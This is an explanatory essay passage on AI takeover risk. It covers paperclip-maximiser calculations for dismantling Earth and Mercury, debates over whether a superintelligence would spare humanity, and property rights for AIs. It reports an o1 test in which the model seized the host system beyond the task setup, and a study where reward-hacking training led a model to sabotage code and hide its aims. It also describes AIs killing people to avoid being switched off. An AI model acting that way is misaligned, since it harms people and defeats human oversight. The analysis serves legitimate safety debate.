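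That would not be enough to buy food at the new rents, so governments would have to tax rent as well or set land aside. Growing wheat for everyone alive would take about 3.5 per cent of the Earth's land, while making their food with electricity would take less than 0.1 per cent, an area about the size of Iceland. Trammell thinks full automation could lead to more redistribution than today, because governments would no longer have to worry that high taxes discourage productive people from working. A reader of his post fears instead that a few owners of capital would gain enough political power to weaken the welfare state.

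Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare after AGI, but does not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. If that happened, they could not count on going back to work to earn a living.

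## A paperclip maximiser with the Earth as raw material

In the wage models, the owners of land and machines still want things that people can provide, such as a haircut from a human barber. An AI that owned everything might not value any of these things. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Hardly anyone expects an AI with literally this goal, but its simplicity makes it possible to calculate the last step of the argument about human workers, because every tonne of rock, watt of sunlight and hour of human work can be valued in paperclips.

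### Two versions of the story

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the example to a wide readership. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses it twice. Bostrom first mentions an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the AI's goals. The AI then turns the whole Earth, followed by more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

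*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention of the paperclip maximiser, on a mailing list. In the version that Yudkowsky says he intended, the builders give the AI a goal unrelated to paperclips, but its internal workings end up directed at something that looks completely arbitrary to people, such as a molecular squiggle shaped like a paperclip. Many readers instead took the story to be about a careless instruction.

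The two versions call for different precautions. In Bostrom's story, programmers write the AI's goal directly, so they can prevent the disaster by writing a better goal. That would not help in Yudkowsky's version, where the AI ends up with a goal that nobody chose. His version is closer to how developers build AI today, since they train systems on examples and rewards and cannot write in a goal directly.

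Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that the AI would keep its goal. Changing the goal would lead to fewer clips, so it would be a mistake by the AI's present standards. The engineer Keith Henson doubted this. He suggested that an AI that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, then to report covers, and finally to magnetic storage, which makes paper unnecessary. Yudkowsky (2004), in the mailing-list message *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, had argued that "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated." Henson's AI would be trying to help people organise documents, whereas a paperclip maximiser could understand what clips are for without adopting that purpose as its goal.

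### Why factories come first

Suppose that a self-copying factory can spend a year either making 100 tonnes of clips or building a second factory. If it makes clips from the start, it will have made 2,000 tonnes after 20 years. If it and its descendants build factories for 19 years and make clips only in the 20th, they will produce about 52 million tonnes, roughly 26,000 times as much. An AI maximising clips would therefore make hardly any for a long time, and to an observer it would look much like any other rapidly growing industry.

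The AI would also be patient. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines its goal as the number of clips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. If clips can last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years reduces the total by only one part in 100,000, so the AI would gain by waiting that long for even slightly more clips. It would also want energy, scientific knowledge and spacecraft, since all of them lead to more clips.

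Factories are made of useful material too. Once the AI had used up all other material, it could turn most of them into clips and keep only what it needed to protect the rest.

### Following the iron

Most paperclips are steel, which is almost entirely iron. Iron makes up about a third of the Earth's mass, or 1.9 × 10^24 kg, enough for about 2 × 10^27 clips of one gram each. Most of it is very hard to reach. The table lists the sources of iron from easiest to hardest to reach. The last column shows how many times a 100-tonne seed would have to double to weigh as much as the iron in each source.

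| Source | Iron (kg) | One-gram clips | Doublings from a 100-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel in use and scrap | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^16 | 28 |
| Known ore deposits | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^17 | 31 |
| Ordinary rock in the crust | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 54 |
| Mantle | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 61 |
| Core | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 64 |

Bridges, cars and rich ore would supply the first factories with iron. After that, the AI would have to use ordinary rock, which contains about 5 per cent iron, compared with 60 per cent or more in the best ores. The crust holds millions of times as much iron as all known deposits, but less than a thousandth of the planet's total.

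Nearly nine-tenths of the Earth's iron is in the core, which begins about 2,900 kilometres down. The deepest hole ever drilled is just over 12 kilometres deep, and at much greater depths hot rock would flow and close a shaft. To reach the core, the AI would have to remove the entire mantle. The advantage would be that the core's iron is already metallic, whereas most iron in the crust and mantle is bound to oxygen.

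The AI could also use the mantle. Oxygen, silicon and magnesium make up about 60 per cent of the Earth, and nearly all of the magnesium and most of the oxygen are in its rock. Silicon is the main material of computer chips and solar cells, and with oxygen it forms glass. Magnesium is a light structural metal, and spacecraft can use oxygen as propellant. An AI that planned to make clips beyond the Earth would need great quantities of computers, solar cells and spacecraft, so it would have a use for almost everything it dug up.

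The scarcity of iron depends on what counts as a paperclip. If clips can be made of any solid material, the whole Earth would yield about three times as many as its iron alone. If size does not matter either, the AI would make them as small as possible. A gram of iron contains about 10^22 atoms, so the iron in a one-gram clip would be enough for about a billion billion clips of 10,000 atoms each.

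The Sun contains more than a thousand times as much iron as the Earth, but its iron is much harder to extract. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface out of its gravity takes about 190,000 megajoules, about 3,000 times as much as from the Earth's surface, and only about one kilogram in 750 of the Sun's material is iron. A maximiser would want the Sun's light first, though it might eventually go there for iron.

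### The energy bill for a planet

Clips piled up in a heap the size of a planet would crush one another under their own weight. To use all of the Earth's iron, the AI would have to spread the clips out in space, and that means lifting the planet out of its own gravity. Imagine removing the Earth one thin shell at a time. Each shell needs enough energy to escape from everything still beneath it. For a ball of uniform density, the total is

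U = (3/5) × G × M² / R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. This gives 2.2 × 10^32 joules for the Earth. The true figure is about 2.5 × 10^32, because so much of the mass lies deep in the dense core. About four-fifths of the energy would go on removing the crust and mantle.

Lifting the material against gravity takes an average of 42 megajoules per kilogram, less than half the 100 megajoules that earlier estimates allowed for making a kilogram of machinery. If the AI also turns everything it lifts into machinery, most of the energy therefore goes into manufacturing. The next table uses the 100-megajoule figure.

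| Task | Energy (joules) | Sunlight reaching the Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the iron in known ore into machinery | 2 × 10^22 | 1½ days | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Lift all of Mercury out of its own gravity | 1.8 × 10^30 | 330,000 years | 80 minutes |
| Turn the Earth's crust into machinery | 2.7 × 10^30 | 490,000 years | 2 hours |
| Lift all of the Earth out of its own gravity | 2.5 × 10^32 | 45 million years | About a week |
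| Turn all of the Earth into machinery | 6 × 10^32 | 110 million years | 18 days |

Nuclear fuel from the Earth would make little difference. On Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, all the deuterium in the oceans would provide about 1.5 × 10^31 joules, or 6 per cent of the energy needed to lift the planet's material into space. Ordinary hydrogen would provide far more, but nobody knows how to build a power station that fuses it as the Sun does. To use the mantle and core, an AI would almost certainly have to collect power in space first.

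### Mercury as a worked example

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how to collect that power by dismantling Mercury. They were writing about why nobody has seen aliens, and wanted to show that a civilisation with full automation could easily send probes to every galaxy within reach. In their main designs, the launches would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. To capture that energy, the civilisation would build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

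The swarm would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it would be made into new collectors that send power back. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight arrives as usable power and that a tenth of this power is used to launch material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. They also assume that processing the material and putting the collectors into orbit takes five years, and that half of the planet's material is suitable.

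Under these assumptions, a square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, which leaves 0.3 gigawatts for launching material, enough for about 34 kg a second. In five years the machines launch about 5 million tonnes. Half of that makes nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors at the design's 3.9 kg per square metre. Six rounds of such growth would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet disappears in the last four years.

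Their calculation treats energy and the five-year delay as the only limits. But the excavators, launchers and collector factories would also have to multiply about 700-fold every five years, or double roughly every six months. If they doubled once a year, as most estimates suggest the first robot factories would, surrounding the Sun would still take only about 55 years.

Waste heat is a more serious problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post on the proposal, calculates that the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 K if all of the Sun's output reached Mercury and turned into heat. Rock melts at about 2,000 K and boils at about 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K. The post therefore calculates how long the work would take if the surface had to stay below each of these temperatures and every joule used to lift material released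 another joule of heat. The same calculation works for the Earth.

| Surface temperature | Time to dismantle Mercury | Time to dismantle the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 270,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 17,000 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 3,400 years |
| 4,000 K | 50 years | 1,100 years |

Even these times are optimistic, because a planet has less surface from which to radiate heat as it shrinks, which lengthens the work by about two-thirds. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting. If the rest all became heat on the planet, the work would take about nine times as long. The post discusses ways around the limit, including tungsten barges floating on lava and antimatter charges that throw rock into space without leaving machinery on the hot surface, but its author is pessimistic about several of them.

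The Sun emits enough energy in a week to take the Earth apart, but no machinery on the ground could survive the heat of working at that rate. Limiting the heat would stretch the work over at least thousands of years, which a patient maximiser would accept, unless the AI found a method that needed no equipment on the ground.

The heat limit is a much weaker obstacle to the AI capturing the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest collectors made of film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone would need about 0.1 per cent of Mercury's mass, or a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt. The blog post shows that removing a small fraction of a planet takes about five-thirds of that fraction of the energy needed to take the whole planet apart. Launching the film from Mercury could therefore take about 20 years, even at 1,000 K. Asteroids would be easier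 to keep cool because they are small and widely scattered.

A complete swarm with Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency would take about four hours to collect the 1.8 × 10^30 joules needed to dismantle Mercury. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports an objection from the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, who had help from the astronomer Phil Plait and calculated that the collectors would need 174 years. For it to take that long, they would have to capture only about a millionth of the Sun's output.

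Making clips from Mercury would also take less energy than making them from the Earth's interior. Mercury is about 70 per cent metal, mostly iron, and taking it apart against its own gravity requires about 8 megajoules for each kilogram of metal, compared with about 130 for each kilogram of iron from the Earth. An efficient maximiser would start with the Earth's surface, because its first factories would be there, then move on to small bodies and Mercury before the Earth's mantle. People could not expect to survive until then, because the early stages would be enough to kill them.

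### The atoms in people

Yudkowsky (2008) summarised the danger in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. A paperclip maximiser could indeed use those atoms, but they would be almost worthless to it. All human bodies together weigh about 4 × 10^11 kg, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. An adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for four clips. The world's steelworks take less than ten minutes to produce as much iron as all living people contain. Burning every human body would release about as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth in 20 seconds.

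The land that produces a person's food is worth hundreds of millions of clips to the maximiser, compared with four for the person's body. The average person's food takes about 5,700 square metres of cropland and pasture. A one-metre layer of ordinary rock under that land contains enough iron for about 770 million clips. At the 20 megajoules per kilogram that steelmaking uses today, solar panels on the same area could power the smelting of enough steel for about 360 million clips every year.

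In an exchange that Caplan (2016) reprints, Yudkowsky made the same point in economic terms, writing that leaving people alive "represents an opportunity cost". An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by not putting a thing to its next best use. The term describes the threat better than the slogan does, because it covers the land, light and air that people use as well as their bodies.

It also estimates how many clips the AI would lose by employing a person. Making a worker's food with electricity would take 500 watts, which could otherwise smelt enough steel for 800,000 clips a year. A mechanic might easily add more clips than that while the factories still needed human repairs, but not afterwards. If she ate food from ordinary farmland, the AI would lose hundreds of times as many clips.

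Heat would probably kill people long before the AI needed their atoms. Releasing 2.2 × 10^16 watts of heat would warm the Earth by 12 °C. If industry stayed within that limit, it could turn all the iron in known ore into machines in about 12 days, but it would need almost 4 million years to convert the crust. An AI that wanted to convert the crust sooner would have to make the surface too hot for people.

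Losing the ground could be just as deadly. Stripping one metre from all the continents would yield only about 0.001 per cent of the crust's iron, but it would remove nearly all the soil in which crops grow. Collectors around the Sun could block the light. Because iron rusts in damp air, the AI might also remove the oxygen to preserve its paperclips.

People might die even earlier if the AI saw them as a threat, since they could try to switch it off or build a rival. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might kill off other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. For a maximiser, a small chance of losing 10^27 clips would outweigh anything a few billion workers could add.

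### Would a real AI want only one thing?

The calculations show what an AI with this goal would do, but not whether anyone will build one. The main objection to the thought experiment is that real AIs may be like people, who want many things and tire of most of them. A person who needs paperclips is satisfied with a box, and an AI's goals may have similar limits.

One argument that advanced AIs would at least behave like maximisers is that they could otherwise be exploited. Suppose that an AI prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader could charge it a little for each swap and keep trading round the circle until the AI's money ran out. According to the argument, an agent can rule out such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising expected utility, which means giving every outcome a score and choosing the action with the highest average score, weighted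 by probability. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out this argument and concludes that it fails. Even if it succeeded, it would not show which outcomes earn points. An AI that scored one point for a box of ten paperclips and no extra points for further paperclips would also be maximising expected utility.

Limited goals can still have unlimited side effects. LessWrong gives the example of an AI that wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts all available matter into computers to do so. An AI that wanted exactly ten paperclips might keep building sensors to check that it had not miscounted. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a forum post, claims that we do not know how to ask for ten paperclips without causing a massacre. This is too strong, because people already give AI systems limited tasks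 every day, and the systems usually stop when they finish. The post is more convincing when it warns that this may not continue as AIs become more capable, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give them the values we want.

Yudkowsky answers the objection about many goals differently. Suppose training leaves an AI with a hundred separate wants. If 99 have limits and one does not, the AI can always do a little better on that one by using more energy, so it still has a reason to capture all of the Sun's output. He also argues that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working successor, and that companies would replace an AI that did little with a more profitable one. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that went to live quietly in the woods with a solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another.

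The point about companies is persuasive when it comes to effort, since a business will pay more for an AI that keeps trying. But businesses also want AIs that stop when told, and few would buy one that seized a power station to finish a task. The point about a hundred wants is logically sound if at least one of them has no limit. It can also work in people's favour if one of them is a wish for people to survive.

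Yudkowsky's example of an AI that tries hard is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024. Testers asked it to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the target computer failed to start. The model found another mistake in the test set-up, gained control of the system that ran the targets, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the text. This shows that training on difficult problems can produce persistence and unexpected methods, but it isn't evidence of an unlimited goal, because the task was to retrieve one piece of text and the model had no further use for the computers after that.

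The computer scientist Venkat Arun agrees that the maximiser would be a catastrophe for humanity, but he questions whether it would leave a barren world. He suggests that rogue machines might break away from the main system and evolve, much as some viruses may have begun as escaped pieces of cells. Endless production might then lead to exploration, conflict and even culture. This is possible, though it would not help the people who had lived there before, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have every reason to check its copies for errors and destroy any that broke away.

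### What trained systems show

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 fit neither a pure maximiser nor a harmless assistant. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to describe all of a model's choices with one scale of values. This worked better for larger models, which is some evidence that more capable systems have more consistent preferences, as the argument about cheating implies. But the preferences covered many subjects, and choosing between two sentences does not show that a model would work towards a goal for years.

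*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, offers evidence against this scenario. They separated models' errors into those that repeated in the same direction, as a wrong goal would produce, and those that varied from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned, the greater the share of errors that varied, and larger models were not reliably more consistent on the hardest tasks. An AI that fails like this might cause serious accidents, but it would struggle to carry out a plan to dismantle a planet. However, the paper studied present systems, and an AI able to run thousands of factories without help would already have overcome much of this inconsistency.

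Yudkowsky's claim that training can produce goals nobody intended has better support. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and hide its aims in other situations, although nobody had trained it to do either. The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the model did not develop its goal unaided.

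None of these models showed an unlimited preference for a single thing. Mazeika's models valued human lives, among other things, but they valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others.

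## Would a superintelligence leave the Earth its sunlight?

A paperclip maximiser would kill people, but an AI can make people useless as workers without harming them. People arguing about AI and work often confuse three outcomes that have different causes.

| What happens to people | How it comes about | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed but provided for | Machines do the work, and people live on rents, shares or public support | Who owns the machines and how governments tax them |
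| Priced out of food and energy | The owners of machines outbid people who own little | Whether the law reserves land and energy for people |
| Killed or displaced | An AI takes land and sunlight without paying, or ruins the climate | What the AI wants and what it can get away with |

People could go hungry without anyone breaking a law. But an AI that seized their farmland would be ignoring their property rights, so a large bank balance would not protect them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the danger of extinction as a form of unemployment. He says he would then have to call wars and revolutions unemployment problems too.

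### A share worth $77

Some people expect even an indifferent superintelligence to leave the Earth alone, because the Solar System has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He supposes that the AI surrounds the Sun with collectors, and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. A planet of radius R at a distance d from the Sun receives

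share = πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

of the Sun's light. For the Earth this is 4.5 × 10^-10, or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is rich, Yudkowsky argues, and a superintelligence with no interest in people would not give up the light either.

An AI that pursues its goals consistently would take the light if

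value of the light > cost of taking it + value it places on the people who need it

Yudkowsky assumes that the AI places no value on people, that more energy always helps it achieve its goal, and that it is powerful enough to take the light with almost no effort. If all three premises hold, the right-hand side is practically zero, so even a tiny gain is worth having.

Yudkowsky also remarks that all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, which is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore keep them alive even if the Earth were its only planet. In his view, human survival depends entirely on whether the AI wants people to live, not on the size of the Solar System.

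A gap in the collectors might not be enough to save the Earth. A commenter pointed out that the collectors would give off infrared, and that the Earth might receive about as much of it as it does sunlight. This would more than double the heat the planet absorbs and push it far past the runaway greenhouse limit. The AI would also have to shield the Earth or send the heat elsewhere, so the price is somewhat more than $77.

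### How much would the AI have to care?

Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given around $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. He could not afford to give $77 to everyone alive, but the AI would have only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky replies that even if Arnault gave $77 to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible causes. The AI would therefore need some reason to choose the Earth.

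Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks a superintelligence might well have a reason to spare people. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on respecting gods they doubt exist. He argues that if an AI cared about people even that little, its concern would outweigh what it gained by killing them.

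Christiano expects delay to be most of what an AI would lose by sparing people. An AI that kept the Earth livable while it built up its industry would expand into space later, probably by about a month. During that delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of its reach. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could get to galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so a year's delay loses 3 parts in 16.5 billion of it, and a month's delay loses one part in 66 billion.

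That is a tiny share, but the region within reach contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, so the AI would lose about a third of a galaxy by waiting a month. How much this matters depends on how the AI values what it loses. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people and gain only 1,000 from using the Sun, so it would not kill them for the Sun's energy. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI loses about a trillion points for each day it waits, so it would accept a delay of only about ten minutes to avoid killing everyone.

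An AI that cared only slightly about humans would therefore leave the Earth its sunlight if it set aside a small share of its wealth for minor goals, or if it valued each extra star less as it acquired more. People tend to behave like this, and an AI trained on human writing might too, though a pure maximiser would not.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slight concern would help even then. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI's other wishes would distort any wish to preserve people. A person who loves nature might still want to remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI might likewise want to edit the people it preserved. It could also grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly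 in the right way is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good values.

Christiano replied that helping someone without doing them terrible harm is not such a rare skill, and that an ordinary helper tries something else if creatures strongly dislike the help they are offered. Soares answered that people might agree to one small change after another and end up as something they would have refused to become at the start. He conceded at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

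The models in Mazeika's experiments showed concern for human lives, which suggests that it isn't safe to assume a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans. But the models were also biased towards some countries, which is the kind of distortion that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes, has estimated the odds only for futures in which AIs take control against their developers' intentions. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive is not enough at about 20 per cent. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70 per cent chance that the AIs have a motive and that it is enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of extinction at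 25 per cent. The reader who proposed the points system shares many of his intuitions but thinks there is at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care even a little. Since two people who reason in much the same way disagree this much, their guesses are weak evidence for any particular number.

### Trade against seizure

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone if taking their property were more trouble than it was worth. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Matthew Barnett argues that an attacker would have to fight people who resisted, overcome the laws and norms against such attacks, and accept that other AIs might no longer trust it. He stresses that even small drawbacks would be enough if the gain were smaller still. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but presumably the occupation would cost more than it brought in.

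Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone had time to resist, so it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Barnett also seems to underestimate what it would gain. He considers the atoms in human bodies, which are almost worthless, but the attacker would also get people's land, mines and power stations. Soares adds that killing people would stop them from building a rival. Carl Shulman, who agrees with most of Christiano's comment, answers that an AI could instead assign several superintelligent guards to each person, which would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

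Barnett's point about trust among AIs is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on people's ability to defend themselves. If several AIs need rules about property, those rules might protect human owners too. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They point out that a farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief, and that AIs could likewise respect one another's property but not ours. AIs might also inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People could not take part in such agreements, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

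Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that people will simply own the machines with a story about a city that legally belongs to mice. The human residents are supposed to obey the mice and use the city's property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would soon be in charge.

Unlike the mice in the comparison, people will at first be able to sign contracts, hire lawyers and switch off AIs, and the first powerful AIs will do business with them under existing law. Barnett thinks that these AIs may get rich within that system instead of overthrowing it. Human law does protect some very weak owners, such as small children, but the adults who enforce it were once children themselves, and AIs would have no such tie to people. European colonists often respected one another's land titles while taking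 land from Native Americans, so a property system that works among the strong does not necessarily protect the weak.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that present law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib describes a peaceful arrangement in which AIs with goals of their own take Jupiter, say, and people keep the Earth. He and Goldstein do not expect it to last under today's rules. The law lets people switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, and the AI can own nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future trade by attacking.

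Suppose that seizing everything would bring an AI a gain of 50, while trade brings it 10 a year. Within six years it would have earned more by keeping the peace. But if machines learn to make everything that people sell more cheaply than people can, the gain from trade shrinks towards zero while the gain from seizure stays at 50. Property rights for AIs would therefore work best while people were still useful, which gives little protection against the danger in the argument about human workers. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. People would then lose access to food and energy through lawful purchases instead of violence.

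### Before the move into space

Leaving the Earth its sunlight is a small sacrifice only for an AI that can collect the rest of the Sun's output. While industry is confined to the Earth, people use a large part of the available resources, with farmland now covering nearly a third of all land. The table expresses each share as a part of Arnault's fortune.

| What the AI leaves to people | Share | Equivalent part of $170 billion |
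|---|---|---|
| Today's farmland | 31% of the Earth's land | $53 billion |
| Land for food made with electricity | 0.07% of the Earth's land | $120 million |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output | $77 |
| 800 gigawatts for human bodies | 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output | Less than a tenth of a cent |

By leaving people their farmland, an Earth-bound AI would give up a share of its resources hundreds of millions of times larger than it would by leaving them the Earth's sunlight after it had expanded into space. It could reduce the farmland share about 450-fold by making people's food with electricity, but it would have to build the food factories before it took the fields.

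Keeping the climate livable would also limit how much heat industry could release on the ground. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth is much more likely to kill people by wrecking the climate than by blocking the Sun. His estimate of a month's delay assumes an AI could get around the heat limit quickly, for example by moving its growth into space. If its factories doubled only once a year, giving up one doubling would delay it by a year.

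An AI competing with other AIs might take people's land because even a short delay could make it lose, though it would gladly have spared them otherwise. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that grew a few days faster than its rivals might end up with a much larger share of everything. On Davidson and Hadshar's six-year path, the race could be over within months of robots matching the human workforce, before people had arranged any other supply of food.

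An AI that cared a little about people might get them through this period without preserving the world they live in. Greenblatt suggests that it could boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as computer programs. He thinks running people as programs might take only about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, less than keeping their bodies alive would need. He considers this survival if they agree to be run as programs, or would agree on reflection. Soares thinks most people would call it death.
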